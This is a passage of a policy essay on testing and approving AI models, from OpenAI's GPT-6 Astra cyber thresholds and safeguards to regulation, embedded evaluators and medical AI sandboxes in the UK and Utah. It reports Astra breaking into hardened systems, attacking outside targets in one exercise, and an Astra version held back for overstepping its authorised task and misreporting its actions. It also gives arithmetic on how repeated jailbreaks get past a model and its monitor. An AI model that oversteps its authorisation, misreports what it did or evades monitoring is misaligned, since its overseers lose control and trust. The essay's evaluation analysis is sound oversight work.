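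A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and were not allowed to give it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

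Irregular, a security firm, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One could argue that Astra had not yet breached the "many" well-protected systems specified in the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) nevertheless concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and committed the company to the stronger safeguards.

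OpenAI itself then decided that those safeguards were good enough. Its leadership made the decision after an internal advisory group made a recommendation, 27 days after the first announcement had taken effect. People whose revenue depended on the launch therefore decided whether it went ahead. Even so, in late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised task or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

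In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work. Both reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI tightened the default limits, which made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The previous lighter model, released about eight weeks earlier, had only reached High. Restricting a flagship model therefore gives defenders little extra time if a lighter model can soon do much the same.

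### GPT-2 and the older kind of staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued a piece of text, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. These stages differed in the size of the model, unlike Astra's, which differ in who may use which functions.

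People could download GPT-2, so once a version was out, OpenAI could not recall it or stop anyone from using it. Astra runs on servers that OpenAI or its partners control, so OpenAI can tighten limits, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. A release that can be reversed needs less evidence beforehand, provided that someone notices problems quickly.

GPT-2's staged release gave outside researchers nine months to study the model. They surveyed readers on how credible its text seemed and examined how extremists might adapt it, and OpenAI reported their findings. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. There was no comparison group, so the caution may have worked or may have been unnecessary. Other researchers had also trained a model of similar size by August, which limited what OpenAI could gain by waiting longer.

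### What selected users can find

Astra went first to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity defenders. These users are good at noticing unnecessary refusals, false findings and faults that disrupt real work. If a problem affects one organisation in 50, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 100 organisations will run into it. Vetted defenders are much less useful for testing protection against misuse, because they have no wish to misuse the model. The pilot was also due to last only a few days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced on launch day that paying users and developers would get the model over the coming days, and did not make this conditional on what the first organisations found.

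The system card did not include their findings either, since OpenAI published it on the day they got access. Its changelog lists corrections, new products and clearer explanations, but no results from those users. Security researchers have good reason to keep a flaw secret until someone has fixed it, but they could still publish how many hours they used the model, how often it refused legitimate work and how often it went beyond its instructions. Hospitals following DECIDE-AI would report similar information about a sepsis alert.

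Experience with Astra may have influenced later products. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that in early November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained to stay within the targets that a security researcher has authorised. This task is narrower than Astra's and therefore easier to test.

### Safety cases for AI models

Some AI developers have proposed safety cases, the structured arguments used in other industries. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for one when a model reaches certain thresholds, and Anthropic has published sketches of what its own might contain. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which is that the model lacks the skill to do serious harm. OpenAI's case that Astra needs no Critical safeguards in biology is an inability argument, and it depends on tests with uncertain cut-offs.

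In cybersecurity, Astra's results rule out an inability argument, so OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards will work. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cybersecurity jailbreaks. If a separate monitor stopped 90 per cent of the rest, only 0.85 per cent of attempts would get through, but someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also needs evidence that it would detect and block such a person early. The 0.85 per cent figure would also be far too low if the same trick defeated both the model and the monitor. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its monitors to make such shared failures less likely.

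### What the law requires and what companies promise

As of December 2026, developers of the most capable models face a few legal duties and a larger number of promises.

| Source | What it asks of developers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | European Commission, since August 2026 |
| California law | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and report serious incidents | State attorney general, since January 2026 |
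| Illinois law | Undergo audits | Audit duty starts in 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Work with independent outside auditors or evaluators | None, as the accord is voluntary |
| Company pledges | Give outside evaluators access similar to employees' | None |

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

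Under California's main AI law, a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the developer writes the framework and can choose lenient thresholds. Another state law, also in force since January, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

Neither the EU nor California requires official approval before release. An auditor might confirm that OpenAI ran every test in its framework and reported the results honestly, without judging whether Astra was safe enough to release. A certificate would include that judgement, but nobody has yet written the requirements it would need for a model with no fixed task.

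### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and can examine far more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good case that evaluators need this access, because some dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo has an interest in the argument, since it wants to do this work.

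Anthropic started giving employee-level access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in October. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted content.

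Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of an Anthropic risk report but still needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and that the companies choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, also asks that evaluators have full editorial control and that no payment depend on their findings.

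OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access. He thinks the terms may still satisfy the White House accord, which is weaker than Altman's pledge. No law obliges OpenAI to keep that pledge.

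Even full access is only a means of gathering evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states. METR's presence at Anthropic will be most useful if METR publishes what it checked, what it could not see and where it disagreed with the company.

### Whether the danger is in the model or its use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, because the request doesn't include that information. On this view, a safety test has no clear meaning unless it specifies the setting in which the model will be used. In the UK institute's exercise, changing the instructions cut Astra's attacks on outside targets from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent, which gives this view some support.

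The opposing view is that some abilities are dangerous in almost any context where the wrong person can use them. With its default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that required it to demonstrate how a software flaw could be exploited, compared with 92 per cent under the settings for vetted defenders. The settings controlled who could use the ability but did not remove it from the model, so they would not stop a thief who copied the model or an attacker with a good enough jailbreak.

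Both views are right about different dangers. Only the developer can test for abilities like these before anyone else has the model, and waiting until a particular use causes harm would be reckless. But such tests can't show whether Astra will leave an allergy out of a patient's discharge letter, because a model could stay below every capability threshold and still make that mistake.

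## Approving a specific tool built on a general-purpose model

A hospital that wants help with discharge letters will probably buy a product made for that job, even if the product is only a thin layer of software around a model like Astra. The product's purpose is narrow enough for a regulator to write down, but the model inside can do far more. AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial, is built this way.

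Suppose the hospital replaces its sepsis alert with a sepsis adviser. A nurse types a note about a patient, and the adviser tells her whether to call a doctor or keep watching, and explains why. A small company built the adviser on a model it rents from a large AI developer.

### Why a narrow purpose does not make a narrow tool

The alert takes numbers from fixed fields, while the adviser takes whatever the nurse types. "Clammy, confused, pulse 118" and "not himself tonight" could describe the same man, and testing the adviser on the first wording gives little evidence of how it will handle the second. Missing information is also harder to spot in a typed note. The alert can show "no score" when a blood test is missing, but a note has no empty field to show that the temperature was left out.

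The adviser may also give different answers to the same note. Suppose one adviser is always wrong about the same 5 patients in 100, and another has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong each time it is asked about any patient. If testers ask about each patient once, both score about 95 per cent. If they ask ten times, the first is still wrong about the same 5 patients, while the second gives at least one wrong answer for about 40. Taking the majority of several answers might make the second more accurate but would not help the first.

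Some products act as agents, which carry out a series of steps such as looking up results and drafting an order. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), many agent failures are visible only in the record of those steps, and testers have no widely accepted measure of when they have tested enough. Mistakes are also more likely in longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently, completes only about 67 per cent of 40-step tasks without a mistake.

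Nurses will also ask the adviser about rashes and drug doses, and it will probably answer. A tool can also go beyond its stated purpose without being asked. TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, took part in the AI Airlock, a UK scheme in which the medicines regulator studies AI devices with the companies that make them. Without active guardrails, about 39 per cent of its real-world notes contained material outside its purpose, compared with 20 per cent with guardrails, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). A disclaimer would not have prevented this, because it does not change what the model writes.

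Finally, the large developer can replace or retire its model at any time. Companies in the Airlock told the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) that outside models can change a product in ways that are hard to trace to a particular event. The change plans that the FDA accepts for bounded devices work best when the manufacturer decides what to change and when.

### Testing again after the model changes

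Suppose the adviser completes its pilot with 300 uses and no dangerous advice. The large developer announces that a new model will replace the old one in 90 days. The small company runs both versions on 500 past notes, including 100 about patients who developed sepsis. The old version catches 80 of the sepsis cases and the new one catches 84.

That apparent small improvement could be due to chance. The new version caught ten patients the old one missed and missed six the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45 per cent of the time. The six new misses deserve more attention than the average. If all six were elderly patients without a fever, the update has introduced a weakness that nurses don't know about.

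| Test | Repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Yes, with several runs per note | The new model may fail on different patients |
| Questions outside the stated purpose | Yes | Guardrails tuned to the old model may not hold |
| Data connections | A quick check of speed and format | The hospital's own systems have not changed |
| Silent trial | Yes, but shorter | The new version can answer the same live notes unseen while nurses use the old one |
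| Experiment with nurses | Yes, if the wording or the kind of error has changed | Nurses may catch a different share of errors |
| Supervised pilot | Yes, but shorter | Nobody has used this version on patients |
| Randomised trial | Usually not | The earlier result may still apply if accuracy and nurses' responses are similar |

The silent trial can be shorter because reviewers can concentrate on patients for whom the two versions give different answers. The update has made no difference where the answers match, but reviewers should still check some of those cases because a hospital needs to know about mistakes that both versions make.

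The experiment with nurses is the easiest test to skip and may be the most important. Suppose the old version gave wrong advice 4 per cent of the time and nurses caught 60 per cent of those errors, so they missed errors in 1.6 per cent of cases. The new version is wrong only 3 per cent of the time, but it writes more persuasively and nurses catch only 40 per cent of its errors. They now miss errors in 1.8 per cent of cases, although the new version is more accurate.

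The pilot's 300 clean uses do not count towards the new version's record. The company can rerun those notes through the new version in minutes, but somebody has to check the answers. Rerunning doesn't work for conversations, because a nurse's follow-up question was a response to the old version's answer, and nobody knows what she would have asked after the new one. Tests of air traffic agents need a simulator for the same reason.

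The hospital should also decide beforehand how large a decline matters. The MHRA found in all three areas it studied that a statistically significant change is not necessarily clinically important. A fall in detection from 80 to 79.5 per cent will be statistically significant if enough notes are tested, though few ward staff would notice it. With only 100 cases of sepsis, even a fall from 80 to 70 per cent could be due to chance.

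If the developer replaces its model four times a year and each round of tests takes two months, the hospital will spend eight months a year testing. The small company therefore needs a contract that guarantees early notice of each replacement and keeps the old version available until the tests are finished, and for some time afterward in case it needs to switch back. A company that can't get those terms should consider running a model on its own servers, where nobody else can change it.

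### Restricting the tool

One way to approve the adviser is to tightly restrict its inputs and outputs. Nurses could fill in a form instead of typing a note. The software could allow only three replies, "call a doctor", "check again in an hour" and "outside my purpose", and prevent the adviser from ordering anything. Testers could then count its mistakes much as they would for the alert.

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes similar limits for agents in laboratories that examine tissue. For example, an agent might be allowed to read only one patient's file and need a person's approval before changing it. Ordinary software would enforce these limits, which is more reliable than asking the model to respect them.

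Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose a larger system of this kind. Each AI "skill" has a registered purpose and may run only at set points in a patient's care. Any change to a model, prompt or rule creates a new version, and developers must identify what else depends on the changed part before release. The plan's four phases are tests of each skill, a silent trial, live evaluation with clinicians in charge, and monitoring. Their example, for osteoporosis care, has nine skills, but it is a design, and they do not claim to have nine validated tools.

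A hospital can restrict the adviser's output without restricting its input. Nurses could type freely, including remarks such as "not himself tonight" that a form has no box for, while the adviser chose from three replies. Testers could still count the wrong choices. Critics can fairly object that restrictions remove the reason for using a general-purpose model, since the old alert may do just as well if the nurse has to fill in a form. A hospital should therefore compare the restricted adviser with the simpler tool before paying for it.

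Restrictions can also fail. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checking agents in drug development, would judge an agent's risk both by what it is supposed to do and by what it could do if its controls failed. An agent that only gives advice but holds a password for the prescribing system is riskier than one without the password, even if its instructions forbid prescribing. The proposal draws on interviews with 18 experts. Its developers, most of whom work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA and the research company IQVIA, applied it to four tasks, such as choosing sites for a drug trial, but have yet to show that different assessors would reach the same conclusions with it. *VITAL* also cites a review that found only seven eligible studies of agents in healthcare, most of them exploratory or simulated.

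### The UK's AI Airlock

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from particular rules. The MHRA uses its sandbox, the AI Airlock, to find where its rules fit AI badly, and taking part does not amount to approval. For the pilot phase, the MHRA accepted five products from 40 applications, and four finished (MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*). For the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, it accepted seven products from 51 applications. Four of the seven went through only what the MHRA calls simulation, which was mostly expert workshops.

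The most useful results came from running TORTUS silently in real clinics as well as in a virtual test. A safety feature that removes invented content worked in both. Another feature, meant to stop users from manipulating the system, greatly reduced out-of-scope content in the virtual test, which included manipulation attempts. It had no significant effect in the clinics because real users were not trying to manipulate the system.

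TORTUS's precision in real use was 0.989. Workshop participants expected doctors to check such a reliable tool less carefully over time, and suggested tracking how long doctors spend on each note and how much they edit it. The MHRA concluded that human oversight changes over a product's life, so a manufacturer can't rely on a single measurement of it.

Another product, from the weight-loss company Numan, showed how a tool's purpose can change gradually. It combined health measurements, a memory of earlier conversations and personal advice. Each feature seemed low-risk alone, but together they led workshop participants to see the product as a medical device instead of a wellness service. A regulator that reviewed each addition separately could miss this combined effect.

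The companies ran the tests and analysed the results themselves (MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*), so the figures for TORTUS are not independent. The scheme is also small, with £1.2 million a year for 2026 to 2029 (MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026)). If it took on another seven products, a year's funding would come to about £170,000 each. It cannot examine every tool this way, so its value depends on whether the lessons become rules for everyone else. The MHRA recommends new guidance on change plans and intended purpose, the topics participants most wanted it to cover.

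### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's sandbox goes further by letting companies do things that state law would otherwise forbid. In January 2026, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for long-term conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient answers questions online, and the system either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It may not prescribe new drugs or renew controlled ones.

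The 12-month agreement protects Doctronic from state discipline for unprofessional conduct, but patients can still sue. Doctronic must report monthly how many requests its AI accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed. Either side can end the agreement at any time (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026)).

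Doctors are supposed to withdraw in three phases, though published accounts differ on the details. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, says that doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The difference is large because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is an average of about 1.3 per drug, so doctors would have checked very few renewals for most drugs.

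The later phases also protect patients less. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 renewals are wrong and doctors spot 80 per cent of the wrong ones they review. If they review every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, four wrong ones get through. If they review every renewal afterwards, all 20 get through, and doctors find 16 of them later. If they review a random tenth afterwards, all 20 still get through, and doctors find one or two.

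Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, and a doctor had to authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The table shows them converted to a rate per 100 requests.

| What the AI did | What doctors thought | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 66 |
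| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor approved | 2 |
| Referred the case | Referral was appropriate | 19 |
| Referred the case | Referral was too cautious | 9 |

The first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97 per cent. The second figure is biased in the AI's favour, because the second doctor looked only at disputed cases and so could raise the score but not lower it. To correct for this, Doctronic should also send some undisputed renewals to a second doctor and count how many that doctor would have stopped.

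The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss a problem the AI never asked about. In May, the state considered whether to require the pilot to use patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026)), which would partly address this weakness.

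About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. An outside red team had found weaknesses that a manipulative user might exploit, although the state thought typical users were well protected. The state had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurements of them for later phases (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

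Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. In April, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that a renewal is a chance to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works (KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*). The state refused to suspend the pilot but later set up a joint working group with the board. As with SMART and the controllers' union, consulting the board earlier would have taken little effort.

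Another risk of a sandbox is scope creep, in which a limited permission gradually grows. In October, Utah approved three more pilots. One lets the company Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, although Doctronic's system may not issue first prescriptions for any condition. This is a modest extension because the acne drugs are applied to the skin, but Utah approved it before Doctronic had published results from any phase in which prescriptions didn't need a doctor's prior approval.

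The state has also improved the terms. Outside evaluators will oversee the new work (KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026)), and Nolla's agreement sets criteria for each gate. Its AI must agree with reviewing doctors at least 95 per cent of the time and must never miss a "hard stop", a reason why a patient should not get the drug (Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026)). Doctronic's renewals would fail the first test at 91 per cent or pass it at 97, depending on whose opinion counts, so the agreement has to specify this. The second test means little without a minimum number of hard-stop cases. If the AI catches all the hard stops in a test with 30 such cases, its true miss rate could still be up to 10 per cent.

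A state that advertises its sandbox to companies may be slow to close a failing pilot. But without a sandbox, patients may ask a general chatbot about their drugs, and nobody will report the results. Utah's arrangement is worth having if independent reviewers confirm the company's figures before doctors reduce their oversight.

### Licensing AI like a trainee

Utah's phases resemble the training of a doctor, who passes exams, treats patients under supervision and gradually gains independence. Some researchers, including the physician Eric Bressman, have called for a similar framework for licensing AI. The sepsis adviser might then have to pass an exam, work with a doctor checking every answer, and later handle simple cases alone. After serious mistakes, a licensing body could reduce the tool's independence or withdraw its licence.

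A licence can cover a range of work without listing every task, which is an advantage over ordinary device approval. But as with Project Bluebird's exam for air traffic agents, a model may pass and then make a mistake that no person who passed would make.

This problem grows with the number of doctors who use the tool. A doctor with a blind spot that affects 1 per cent of her 2,000 patients a year puts 20 at risk. The same blind spot in an adviser used by 500 doctors with as many patients each affects 10,000, and the doctors can't correct one another if they all rely on it. Licensing also depends on the holder remaining the same person, whereas the adviser's supplier can replace its model overnight.

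Supporters can answer most of these objections by licensing a particular version for particular work and using its results under supervision, instead of an exam, to decide how independently it may operate. A new model would then have to qualify separately. The company would have to hold the licence, because the threat of losing a career cannot make software careful. With those changes, however, a licence looks much like device approval plus a staged pilot. It mainly adds a body that can reduce a tool's independence without banning it.

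### Testing that never stops

The 2025 proposal for "dynamic deployment" rests on the view that it makes little sense to freeze a language-model tool, test it once and release it. The proposal treats the model, its users and the way they work as one system that keeps changing. Evaluators would measure that system continuously, and developers would use the results to improve it. This resembles an adaptive trial, in which researchers change the treatment groups according to planned rules.

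Frequent updates leave each version little time to build a record. If nurses use the adviser 3,000 times a year and its version never changes, a year without dangerous advice puts an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. If it changes every month, each version gets 250 uses, and the limit rises to 1.2 per cent. Each update could also harm patients before anyone notices.

But the supplier may change the model anyway, and a hospital that tests only before release will discover a bad update only by accident. It can limit the danger by giving the new version to a random tenth of users while the rest keep the old one. Finding a problem still takes time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in wrong advice from 2 to 4 per cent, the hospital would need about 1,100 uses of each version if it split uses equally between the two. Continuous testing therefore suits tools that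 people use thousands of times a month, and errors that are common and easy to recognise. It is a poor substitute for tests before release when errors are rare and deadly.

### What US device law covers

When medical tools built on language models count as devices, they reach the US market through the same FDA processes as other medical software. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. Broadly, the software must advise health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its interpretation somewhat. It now generally does not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

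The last condition in the law is hard to apply to a language model. The sepsis adviser gives reasons for its advice, but the model generates them the same way it generates the advice, and they may not be what produced it. A nurse can check whether a quoted guideline exists and whether the blood pressure is correct. If she can't reach her own conclusion from that information, the explanation only makes the advice more convincing.

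The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. A general chatbot is usually not subject to device rules because its developer does not sell it for a medical purpose. Two products built on the same model can therefore give a patient the same advice, even though only the one sold as a medical tool needs clearance.

Doctronic deals directly with patients, but the FDA declined to comment on the pilot and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's. Utah can promise only not to enforce some of its own rules, so the FDA could still decide that the system is a device.

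### Who is responsible

The developer of the general model, the company that built the sepsis adviser, and the hospital can all influence the adviser's answers. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that built the adviser is normally its "provider". If the adviser is high-risk, that company has to complete the required assessment, even though it did not train the model.

A hospital can also become the provider, with the provider's duties, by changing what a tool is used for. Suppose it buys a general chatbot for office work and then tells staff to use it to decide which emergency patients to see first. The Act lists that second use as high-risk. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate with the hospital and give it the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Developers of general-purpose models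 must also give companies that build on those models documentation of what the models can and cannot do.

This rule puts responsibility on the organisation that chose the use. That organisation usually knows the most about the use, but it may know little about the model. A hospital that tests its chatbot on a thousand past patients still cannot find out what the developer changed last week. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. For the adviser, that agreement should state how much notice the developer must give before changing the model. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, buyers have to negotiate such terms themselves for now.

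In Utah, the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for running and monitoring its system. Prescriptions from Nolla's AI, however, will carry the overseeing doctor's identification number, and in the final phase doctors may review as few as one in ten prescriptions. The state has agreed not to discipline doctors for taking part, but according to Holland & Knight, it has not changed the standard of care that a court would apply if a patient sued.
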